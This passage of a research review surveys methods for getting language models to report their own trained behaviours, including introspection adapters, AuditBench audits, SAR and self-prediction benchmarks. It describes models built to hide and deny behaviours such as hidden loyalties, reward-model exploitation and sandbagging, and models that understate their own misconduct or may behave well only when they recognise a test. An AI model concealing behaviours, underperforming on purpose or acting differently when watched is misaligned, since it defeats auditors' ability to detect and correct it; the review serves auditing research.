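where p₀ is the probability before this stage, β sets the strength of the training and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the accurate report gains probability relative to the hallucinated one. With Llama 3.3 70B, this stage raised the rate of correct reports both on familiar kinds of behaviour and on unfamiliar ones.

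### Why the adapter works better in larger models

To compare model sizes, Shenoy and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters. They used the same five categories of behaviour for all three, left out the DPO stage, and tested the adapters on behaviours held out from training. With its adapter, the 0.6B model described its behaviour correctly 37.7% of the time and the 14B model 77.3%, a gain of about nine percentage points for each doubling in size. Without an adapter, all three models scored below 10%.

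Larger models may report more accurately because they contain more information about their own dispositions, which the adapter extracts. Alternatively, they may contain no more of this information than small models do, but learn the reporting task better from the same examples. Better training might help small models if they lack only the reporting skill, but no adapter can extract information they don't contain.

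Shenoy and colleagues also shrank the adapter for Qwen3 14B to rank 1 in a single layer, and it still reached 68.9% of the performance of the full version, which had rank 16 and covered every layer. When they replaced it with one fixed vector added at layer 20, the model gave correct reports 2.38 times as often as it did with no adapter. Because this vector is the same for every fine-tuned copy of the model, it cannot contain the description of any particular behaviour, so the details must come from the fine-tuned copy.

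They also looked for the information directly, using the logit lens, a technique that converts activations partway through a network into the words they make most likely. One copy had learned to add a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. Without an adapter, it did not report this habit when asked about itself, but related words appeared in its middle layers and faded before the output. With a rank-1 adapter, the words lasted to the final layer. This is a single illustrative case, but it fits the finding by Atkinson and colleagues that models can describe a preference only when they store it early enough in the network.

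Qwen3 14B probably has usable knowledge of its habits before it is trained to report them. But Shenoy and colleagues tried the tiny adapters only at 14B, so this doesn't explain why the 14B model outperforms the 0.6B model. They expect the gap between tiny and full adapters to narrow as models become more capable. Running the same test at 0.6B and 4B would check this. If a single vector recovered most of the full adapter's performance at 14B and almost none at 0.6B, the case for greater self-knowledge in larger models would be much stronger.

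Accuracy also depends heavily on how a model is trained to report. At 14B, adapters trained on one category of behaviour scored 20.5% on held-out behaviours, while an adapter trained on seven categories scored 64.4%. The base model was the same, so the gain of about 44 points came entirely from the adapter's training. That is slightly more than the 40-point gain across the whole size comparison.

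Larger models may also have had two advantages unrelated to self-knowledge. First, they may have been better at guessing the answers. Some questions named a type of task and asked what rule of thumb the model used for it, which could have made guessing easier, and the grading was lenient enough to accept "I have issues with response length" from a model that writes too much. Second, larger models may have learned the behaviours better, giving them more to report. Even at 14 and 70 billion parameters, though, the copies showed their trained behaviours at very uneven rates.

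A cleaner test would measure the information in a model separately from its ability to put that information into words. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, could measure the information. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to answer the same multiple-choice questions as an introspection adapter, and it often did about as well. If adapters improved with model size in Qwen3 while probes did equally well at every size, the improvement would be due to better reporting. Yoshida and colleagues used only one size from each of two model families, so they could not make this comparison.

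For now, the size result shows that larger models are easier to train to describe themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they know themselves better. Atkinson and colleagues' 32B model reported its preferences faithfully with no training in self-report, which is some evidence that larger models do know themselves better, but it is more than twice as large as any model in the adapter comparison.

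### Models trained not to confess

Held-out behaviours still resemble the ones an adapter trained on. AuditBench is a harder test. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a hidden loyalty to a country, and was trained to deny the behaviour when questioned.

In AuditBench, an AI agent investigates a model by chatting with it and applying whatever auditing tool the agent has. The agent then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. On the Llama 3.3 70B versions, it succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description of their behaviour.

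The 59% is the success rate of an agent with ten guesses, so it is weak evidence of how reliable any single self-report is. Shenoy and colleagues' Qwen3 14B adapters, which had no DPO stage, did much worse when scored on individual reports. Their success rate rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Llama 3.3 70B adapters, also without DPO, averaged 25.6% on AuditBench's misaligned models when their training included benign role-play and 40.5% when it did not. The higher Llama rates are consistent with larger models reporting more accurately, though the two models come from different families.

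Better training can also improve reports without a larger model. *WaXup* (2026) added merged models, made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned ones, to the adapter's training set. As the share of merged models rose from 25% to 75%, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench's Qwen3 14B models rose steadily and varied less between training runs.

Some failures on AuditBench may come from the models being tested rather than the adapter. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the Qwen3 14B models to see whether they had their stated behaviours. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3 14B did. Only seven passed. A self-report that omits a behaviour the model barely has isn't wrong, but the benchmark would count the omission as a miss.

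The reward-model sycophant is a test of whether an adapter can reveal a model's motive as well as its habits. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and it may have biases, such as giving high scores to some irrelevant feature. The sycophant is a language model with 52 behaviours that exploit such biases, and its makers trained it to conceal them. Across 100 general questions, it reported 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. It had learned one of the 16 by generalising, without being trained on it directly.

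That is a large improvement for an adapter trained to report only one behaviour per model. But the sycophantic model never reported that it was trying to please a reward model, the goal that ties its behaviours together. An auditor would have had to infer that goal from the behaviours it listed.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately perform below their real ability. In the institute's own exercise, ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the two models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, against a false-positive rate of 15.8% on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. (The *Introspection Adapters* blog post describes the 15.8% as a share of models, but the paper compares it with a share of answers.)

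The answers rarely described the real behaviour. Most copied the form of the adapter's training examples, claiming for instance that the model would get current-events questions wrong unless the user supplied a password. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter may have reacted to some incidental similarity between these models and its sandbagging examples. They also had no harmless Llama 70B models as a control. The higher rate is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the adapter detected sandbagging.

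All of these adapters learned to report what fine-tuning had added to a base model, but an auditor may want to know about habits the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether adapters could report these by taking two AuditBench models, treating each as the base, and training a new adapter on further fine-tuned copies of it. The adapters named the original hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added after adapter training. The lower rates were still above the 0% these models scored under direct questioning, but they suggest that adapters describe recent changes much better than long-standing traits.

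### Where the adapter fails

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released Qwen3 14B adapter on eight fine-tuned models, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The adapter's hit rate was 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases when the prompt contains a French cue, but 0.00 on one that switches entirely to French after a trigger.

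The two perfect scores, for the French phrases and for replies laid out like a computer terminal, may not show much generalisation. The default settings in the released training script would have put both behaviours in the adapter's training set, though Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm that the released adapter was trained with those settings.

The method used to fine-tune the target model also matters. For five of the behaviours, Kutsyk and Zieliński compared a rank-16 recipe with a rank-64 one. The rank-16 recipe matches the one used to fine-tune the models the adapter was trained on, and the rank-64 recipe leaves the last layers unchanged.

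| Hidden behaviour | Hit rate, rank-16 fine-tuning | Hit rate, rank-64 fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts French phrases | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Switches to French | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Gives false answers | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gives dangerous advice | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Neither recipe is consistently easier for the adapter. Training the missing layers as well did not help the rank-64 French models, whose scores stayed at 0.04 and 0.00. An auditor who didn't know how a model was fine-tuned would have little basis for predicting whether the adapter would work on it.

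When the adapter missed the switch to French, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour, which does more harm than reporting nothing unusual. Most of the wrong answers from the harmless control model were also invented quirks. Across all eight models, 59% of answers were hallucinations. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, which is especially severe when they attach an adapter to the unmodified base model.

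These failures all come from a 14B model. Larger models might hallucinate less, but nobody has published the same test across sizes.

Results from Yoshida and colleagues suggest that unintended side effects may be even harder to report. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that the public had made for many purposes. They measured whether each version had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests, then trained adapters to report the change. On new models and new kinds of harm, a standard adapter reported the direction of change correctly 47.0% of the time for Qwen and 43.6% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%.

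Yoshida and colleagues did better with a redesigned adapter that receives the base model's output and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. It scored 56.3% for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma, the latter barely above the constant guess.

### An adapter for one model at a time

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new adapter for each audit using the model under investigation and its fine-tuning data. It therefore does not rely on transfer from other models.

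The method first looks for a direction in the model's activations that represents the new behaviour. The researchers run the model on up to 500 of its own training examples and on an equal number of ordinary prompts, then subtract the average activations for the ordinary prompts from those for the training examples. The result at layer ℓ is a vector v_ℓ. They then train the adapter on 37 general prompts about the model's behaviour, none of which mentions what the behaviour is, with a loss made of three parts:

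L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

L_CE is the usual next-token loss, which keeps the answers fluent. L_A is the average over eight layers of max(0, η − cos(h_ℓ, v_ℓ)), where h_ℓ is the model's activation at layer ℓ while it answers, v_ℓ is the direction of the behaviour, and η is 0.2. This term penalises the model when the cosine similarity falls below η. On its own, it can make the model perform the behaviour, for example by answering in French. L_S counteracts this by keeping the activations close to a direction associated with describing something in plain English. The weights λ_A and λ_S are 1 and 10.

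SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66 across the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and was above 0.10 on every model. Its hallucination rate was 29%, compared with 59% for the adapter. These figures rely on an AI judge. Independent raters who checked a sample also found fewer hallucinations with SAR, but their labels implied a reduction by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

SAR's reports sometimes went beyond the training data. One model, trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions, had begun to give false answers more widely. The judge classed 420 of its 500 SAR reports as descriptions of this broader tendency, and none of the introspection adapter's. But across the models, the raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had called broad.

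SAR uses the training data, so it might only summarise that data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to five checkpoints of the French-switching model, all from one training run on the same dataset. SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned to switch languages, and rose above 0.50 once the model had mostly learned the behaviour. The reports therefore seem to depend on what the model learned as well as on the training data, though this test covers only one behaviour.

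Even so, SAR is weak evidence that models know themselves. The researchers find the relevant direction and train the model to keep it active while it answers, so they supply much of the access that an introspective model would already need to have. SAR may be more useful for auditing than for testing self-knowledge, though it needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Like the introspection adapter, it identifies behaviours much better than triggers, and it often invents a condition for a behaviour it has named correctly. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried it on Qwen3 14B and a 12B Gemma 4 model, which are too close in size to show whether size has an effect.

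### Rewarding correct predictions

Reinforcement learning can train self-reports without anyone writing the correct descriptions by hand. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions about their own behavior, such as whether a certain edit to a prompt would change their answer or how often their code would contain a loop. The researchers could check the answers by running the same model. A model earned up to 1 point for accuracy and another 0.5 for answering in the required format.

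The score for each of nine kinds of question measures how far a model beat a dummy predictor, which always gives the best constant answer for that model. A score of 0 means the model does no better than the dummy, and 1 is the maximum. Training on a mixture of questions raised Llama 3.1 8B from −0.007 to 0.092, GPT-OSS 20B from 0.080 to 0.127, and Qwen3 8B from 0.108 to 0.120. The same training also improved the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3, so the method does not require a large model.

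Part of the gain came from models learning to format their answers so the scoring program could read them. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better self-prediction accounted for 88% of the improvement in raw scores for Qwen3 8B, 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS. Qwen's raw scores improved the least of the three, so its gain in self-prediction was small despite the high share.

Zeng and colleagues tested for privileged access, meaning whether trained models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. When estimating how likely an edit was to change an answer, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen scored 0.129 when predicting itself, while GPT-OSS scored 0.067 when predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 when predicting itself, while Qwen scored 0.085 when predicting GPT-OSS. But Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour better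 than Llama did.

The Llama result means that accurate self-prediction after training is not enough to show privileged access, since general skill at predicting language models could produce the same score. The result does not rule out such access, because Llama started out much weaker at these questions, and a more capable model can predict better than a weaker one that has better information.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that models they fine-tuned to predict themselves also began to behave more like other models, which made them easier to predict without any self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues accounted for part of this by measuring each model's behaviour again after training and comparing its predictions with those of a new dummy predictor, which always makes the same guess. That is a much weaker baseline than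 the predictions of another capable model.

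## Comparing what unmodified models predict about themselves with what they do

When researchers train a habit into a model, they know what a correct self-description would be. Ordinary training also produces habits that nobody planned, such as giving in to a pushy user, and researchers can check a model's descriptions of those only by measuring its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar did this in September 2026 on a larger scale than earlier studies, and added controls to test whether a model's answers were specific to that model.

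### Turning self-description into a prediction

The study covers nine evaluations. Seven measure knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when a user objects), reward hacking (choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points), lying under pressure, using forbidden tools under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail. The other two come from a simulated airline help desk and measure how often the model breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human.

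Each evaluation consists of conditions, which are groups of similar situations. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each condition and compared those rates with its predictions. The score is the correlation between the two across conditions, averaged over all pairs of model and evaluation. A model that predicts the same rate in every condition scores zero.

There are twelve entries from six labs. Six are for small or mid-size models, and the other six are for the three frontier models, each run once without reasoning and once with a little reasoning.

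Even a perfect prediction would not correlate perfectly with the measured rates, because the rates are noisy. A model that truly gives in 30% of the time will often show a rate of 20% or 40% in a batch of 20 questions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation. They take the square root of the measurement's reliability, which is the correlation they would expect between two repeats of the measurement. They discard any case with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. This rule depends only on measured behaviour, so it cannot favour one way of predicting over another.

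They also guarded against choosing their methods to fit the results. They used one part of the data, and only the six smaller models, to choose the wording of each question. Then they fixed every setting, wrote down what they expected to find, and scored the remaining data once. Nine of the thirteen expectations held, one held in part and three failed.

### Would Llama give in?

The sycophancy evaluation, for example, uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark with 57 subjects, and treats each subject as a condition. The model answers 20 questions per subject, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons.

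When asked in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer, Llama 3.3 70B answered zero for every subject. Because this prediction never varied, it could not correlate with the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar then gave the model the most help they could by showing it each test question with the user's objection and asking what it would do. These predictions, averaged by subject, had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour.

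The average rate at which the other models gave in on each subject predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama's own predictions did, with a correlation of 0.37. Llama tends to give in on the same subjects as the other models.

### Asking about "you" adds almost nothing

The same ordering appears across all nine evaluations.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
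| The model's self-report, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's self-prediction, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's self-prediction, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general, with the items | 0.28 |
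| Other models' self-predictions, with the items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Giving the model more information improves its predictions, but asking about the model itself does not. With the test items shown, predictions scored 0.03 lower when the question asked about "you" than in the control, which asked about a generic subject (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03). This result is consistent with at most a very small benefit from asking about the model itself.

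The figure of 0.35 for other models' self-predictions somewhat overstates their advantage, because averaging many answers cancels out individual errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively. This self-advantage of 0.02 would be much larger if the answers reflected much self-knowledge.

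A null result like this means little if models all behave alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of each behaviour is specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.8, the share would be 0.44. The actual estimates range from about 0.04 for knowledge, where models do poorly on the same subjects, to about 0.97 for breaking airline policy.

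The airline evaluation should therefore be the best place to find self-knowledge, but it is one of the weakest tests because it has only seven scored conditions per model, and the model sees just the opening of a long interaction before predicting how it will end. The demographic-bias evaluation is more useful, with a share of about 0.76 and 33 conditions. Self-predictions there contained information that the other models' average behaviour lacked (a partial correlation of 0.15, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.26). This is the best sign of self-knowledge in the study, but answers to the generic question scored exactly as well on that evaluation, so the extra information may come from reading the test items carefully.

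The result doesn't seem to depend on the generic question still addressing the model as "you" when describing the situation, though the model could have imagined itself there and reported what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models by rewriting everything except the test items in the third person. When the models could see the items, the question about the model scored 0.37 and the generic one 0.38.

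### A flattering shift

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general does change the rate they predict. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19 points). When models saw the test items, the difference fell to 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted a rate 7 points higher for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

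Models seem to answer the two questions differently, usually stating a policy ("I would not") when asked what they would do and estimating a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In the phrasing experiment, 72% of individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% about a generic agent. Spelling out the misconduct made the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would reward-hack 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero once the question explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

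Asking about a generic agent removes most of the understatement but does not make individual predictions more accurate. The average absolute error was 0.27 for the generic question and 0.25 for the direct one. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate behaviour, but they added the comparison of levels after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

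### Frontier models against smaller ones

Blandfort and Pawar compared model tiers on only four evaluations (knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy and reward hacking), because some frontier models hardly vary on the others. Direct self-reports from frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from smaller models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When the models could see the test items, frontier models averaged 0.36 and smaller ones averaged 0.32.

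This null result does not show that the tiers are equal. The interval includes both a decline of 0.12 and an improvement of 0.17, which is about four times the overall score for self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar had decided beforehand to call the tiers equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 0.05 of zero, and it was far too wide. A decline would also have been hard to detect, because the smaller models' direct self-reports had almost no accuracy to begin with.

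There is weak evidence of a trend when models are compared by capability instead of tier. Across the twelve entries, accuracy on the knowledge test correlated with self-report scores at 0.48, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). The entries come from only nine underlying models, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from twelve separate models. For predictions made with the test items in view, the correlation with capability was 0.04.

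The closest thing to a same-family comparison is between DeepSeek V4 Flash and the frontier model V4 Pro, both with low-effort reasoning. Their direct self-reports scored 0.10 and 0.09. When the models could see the items, self-prediction scored 0.14 for Flash and 0.28 for Pro. The generic question, about AI agents in general, scored 0.32 for Flash and 0.27 for Pro, so Pro's answers about itself scored only about as well as either model's answers about AI agents in general.

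The same pattern holds for reasoning. Frontier models averaged 0.21 on item-informed self-prediction without reasoning and 0.33 with it, while their average on the generic question rose from 0.17 to 0.34. Better predictions of AI behaviour in general account for the gain in self-prediction without any improvement in self-knowledge.

Floor effects could hide a trend. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any test condition, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. Blandfort and Pawar had to drop nine such cases, eight of which involve frontier models. GPT-5.5 had also predicted that it would never use the tools, and on these tests it was right. But every model made the same prediction, including smaller ones that did use the tools. Counting correct predictions would therefore make GPT-5.5 look better at describing itself than those smaller models, although only its behavior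 differed from theirs.

Models' awareness of being tested could also hide a trend. All nine evaluations are public, and some of the forbidden tools are conspicuous. A model that recognises the test may behave well during it but differently elsewhere. If more capable models do this more often, their measured rates would not show the variation that accurate self-reports should track, and a truthful account of their ordinary behaviour would be scored as wrong. The controls in this study cannot detect this effect.

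Another benchmark gives no clear ordering either. Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models before any training in self-prediction, and the ranking changed from task to task. Some smaller and mid-tier models beat a constant guess by more than stronger frontier models did when predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Raw accuracy would be misleading because a model whose answer changes in 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading addition to the prompt would not change their answer. It moved GPT-5.5 from the correct answer, 623, to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten.

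### Experiments that find privileged access

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from an older paper, *Looking Inward* (2024). Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about their own responses, such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If a model's knowledge of itself came only from the training examples, the other model should have predicted that behaviour equally well.

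Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

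Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no further questions about GPT-4o itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to work out both its answer and a property of that answer in one step. This is an early hint that self-prediction improves with capability, but it comes from a single weaker model that differed from the others in much more than size.

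The main objection is that a model may predict itself better than other models do only because similar models predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey describes later work that found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce. Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better because they can draw on their own learned concepts, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing.

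These results conflict less with Blandfort and Pawar than they seem to. Binder and colleagues asked about a model's response to a single prompt, which was in the model's context. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the model could internally arrive at "Fuji" and report the second letter. It can't use this shortcut to predict how often it gives in to users across a whole subject. The self-advantage also disappeared when they tested sycophancy. Llama predicted its own changes of answer with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's changes with 76.5%. Models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

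The studies also compare self-prediction with different baselines. A second model trained on a limited set of examples may predict the first model less accurately than the first predicts itself because it learned the first model's habits poorly. The average behaviour of other models requires no such learning and captures whatever the models have in common, so it is harder to beat for broad tendencies. It would help little in predicting the second letter of a word, where models have less in common.

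One of Blandfort and Pawar's side experiments may connect the two sets of findings. They showed models the test items from two evaluations and asked them to predict how another named model would behave. On the knowledge test, the predictions fitted the predicting model's own behaviour (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading an item seems to start the processing that would produce the model's own response, and this influences its prediction whichever model the question is about. The model would then have some privileged information but be unable to tell which tendencies are its own. The effect appeared in the development data, but the self-advantage on those two evaluations did not replicate on the test data.

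### Training a model on its own record

A model can become much better at predicting its next response without learning much about how it usually behaves. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the single-prompt training from *Looking Inward* on newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its score for self-reports about rates of behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3 30B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, while its self-report score rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

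They also trained four models directly on how often each had answered "yes" to groups of similar questions, then tested whether each could predict its own bias towards "yes" on unfamiliar topics. All four improved, but the training also changed the bias they were trying to predict. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training (0.95) than with its behaviour afterwards (0.85).

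Training again on the new behaviour might correct the description, but it could also move the behaviour again. This problem is more serious for some models than others. Gemma 4 31B's bias moved by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemma's predictions fitted the old and new behaviour about equally well.

Such training can also make a model more typical, so improvement on other evaluations should be compared with any change in how well other models' average behaviour predicts the model. On demographic bias, Gemma's self-report score rose by 0.41, but the other models' average behaviour also predicted Gemma better, by 0.12, leaving a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. No such gain appeared consistently across the other evaluations, so a developer could not train a model on one kind of record and expect it to describe the rest of its behaviour accurately.

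### Self-prediction without special training

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged access without fine-tuning. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word in its own answer, predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose after reasoning, identifies which of five similar questions produced one of its responses, and writes clues that a fresh copy of itself uses to guess a secret word.

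On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), and Naphade and colleagues conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour. This standard is easier to meet than the one in *Looking Inward* because the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour. The similarity objection also applies here. Like the second-character questions, the tasks concern single prompts, so a positive result provides little evidence about rates across situations.

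Larger models did not consistently score higher. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7% over the four tasks, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, came last at 55.8%. GPT-4o did score higher than GPT-4o mini, 66.3% to 61.5%. The scores also depend on how predictable a model's outputs are, so a lower score does not necessarily mean less self-knowledge.

Other recent tests of privileged access gave different results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did itself. The lack of a self-prediction advantage could be due to the models' small size or to the task, which resembles the sycophancy questions where *Looking Inward* also found no advantage.

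*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanations do, even when that other model is stronger. Some of that advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not reason before answering. Explaining a past answer accurately is easier than predicting behaviour in new situations.

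A model can also show self-knowledge through its behavior, without a verbal report. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, told models that their previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can work out what it would have said can avoid repeating it. Newer and larger models were more likely to succeed, though the effect was modest. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that other strategies could not explain. The success of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, suggests that OpenAI's post-training mattered more than size.

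### Questionnaires and consistent answers

Questionnaire studies usually test whether models that describe themselves as cautious, for example, behave more cautiously than other models, rather than whether one model accurately predicts where its own behaviour varies.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, which may not fit language models. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies on the traits the items measured.

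The answers were very consistent, forming five scales with internal reliability of at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. But the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlation, because it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its interval also included zero.

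The choice of judge affects the result. Models' self-reports of how responsive and engaged they are correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of that trait, but at only 0.18 with human ratings. With AI judges alone, these self-reports could have seemed fairly accurate.

Contreras found no link between model size and how models described themselves, but did not test whether larger models' descriptions were more accurate. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It examined whether models' self-reported traits matched the behaviour psychologists would expect from people with those traits. Agreement was near chance in small and mid-size models and only sporadic in frontier ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues similarly found a mismatch between self-reports and advice across 25 models.

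Some agreement between questionnaires and behaviour may come from how an experiment is set up. If a model's questionnaire answers are still in the conversation when it makes its choices, it may act in line with what it has just written. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) calls this within-session context priming and distinguishes it from common-cause coupling, where something stable in the model shapes both the answers and the choices. Presenting the questionnaire and the choices in separate conversations rules out priming.

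Larger models answer questionnaires more consistently. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models human personality tests with the questions in 250 different orders (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*). Larger models' answers to the same question varied less (p < 0.001), but the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 on a five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Rewording the questions made answers vary more in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, so some of their consistency may depend on the exact wording.

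Consistency measures reliability, not accuracy. Tosato and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with their behaviour, and larger models also described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious. A larger model that repeats a favourable self-description more steadily would do better on a consistency check, even if the description were false.

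## Reports about internal states

A disposition shows only over many cases, so checking a model's description of its dispositions takes many measurements. But an experimenter who knows a model's internal state can check the model's report of it in a single trial, and the surest way to know the state is to create it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey did this in Claude models with a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same request with other words leaves a vector that stands for bread in particular:

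v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. Lindsey then added the vector at that layer while the model processed a different prompt, so that h became h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the new prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model cannot get the answer from the text.

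A trial counts as a success only if the model reports noticing something before it writes the injected word, and names the right concept. The order matters because an injected "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own output. Trials without an injection are needed to measure the false-alarm rate, because a model that always claimed to notice something would report every injection whether or not it could detect them.

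Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time on 50 randomly chosen words, using the best layer and injection strength. No production model raised a false alarm in 100 trials. Weak injections usually went undetected, and strong ones took over the answer. For example, after an injection of "dust", the model mentioned a faint speck of dust. Lindsey also injected the vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that the models did not answer yes more often.

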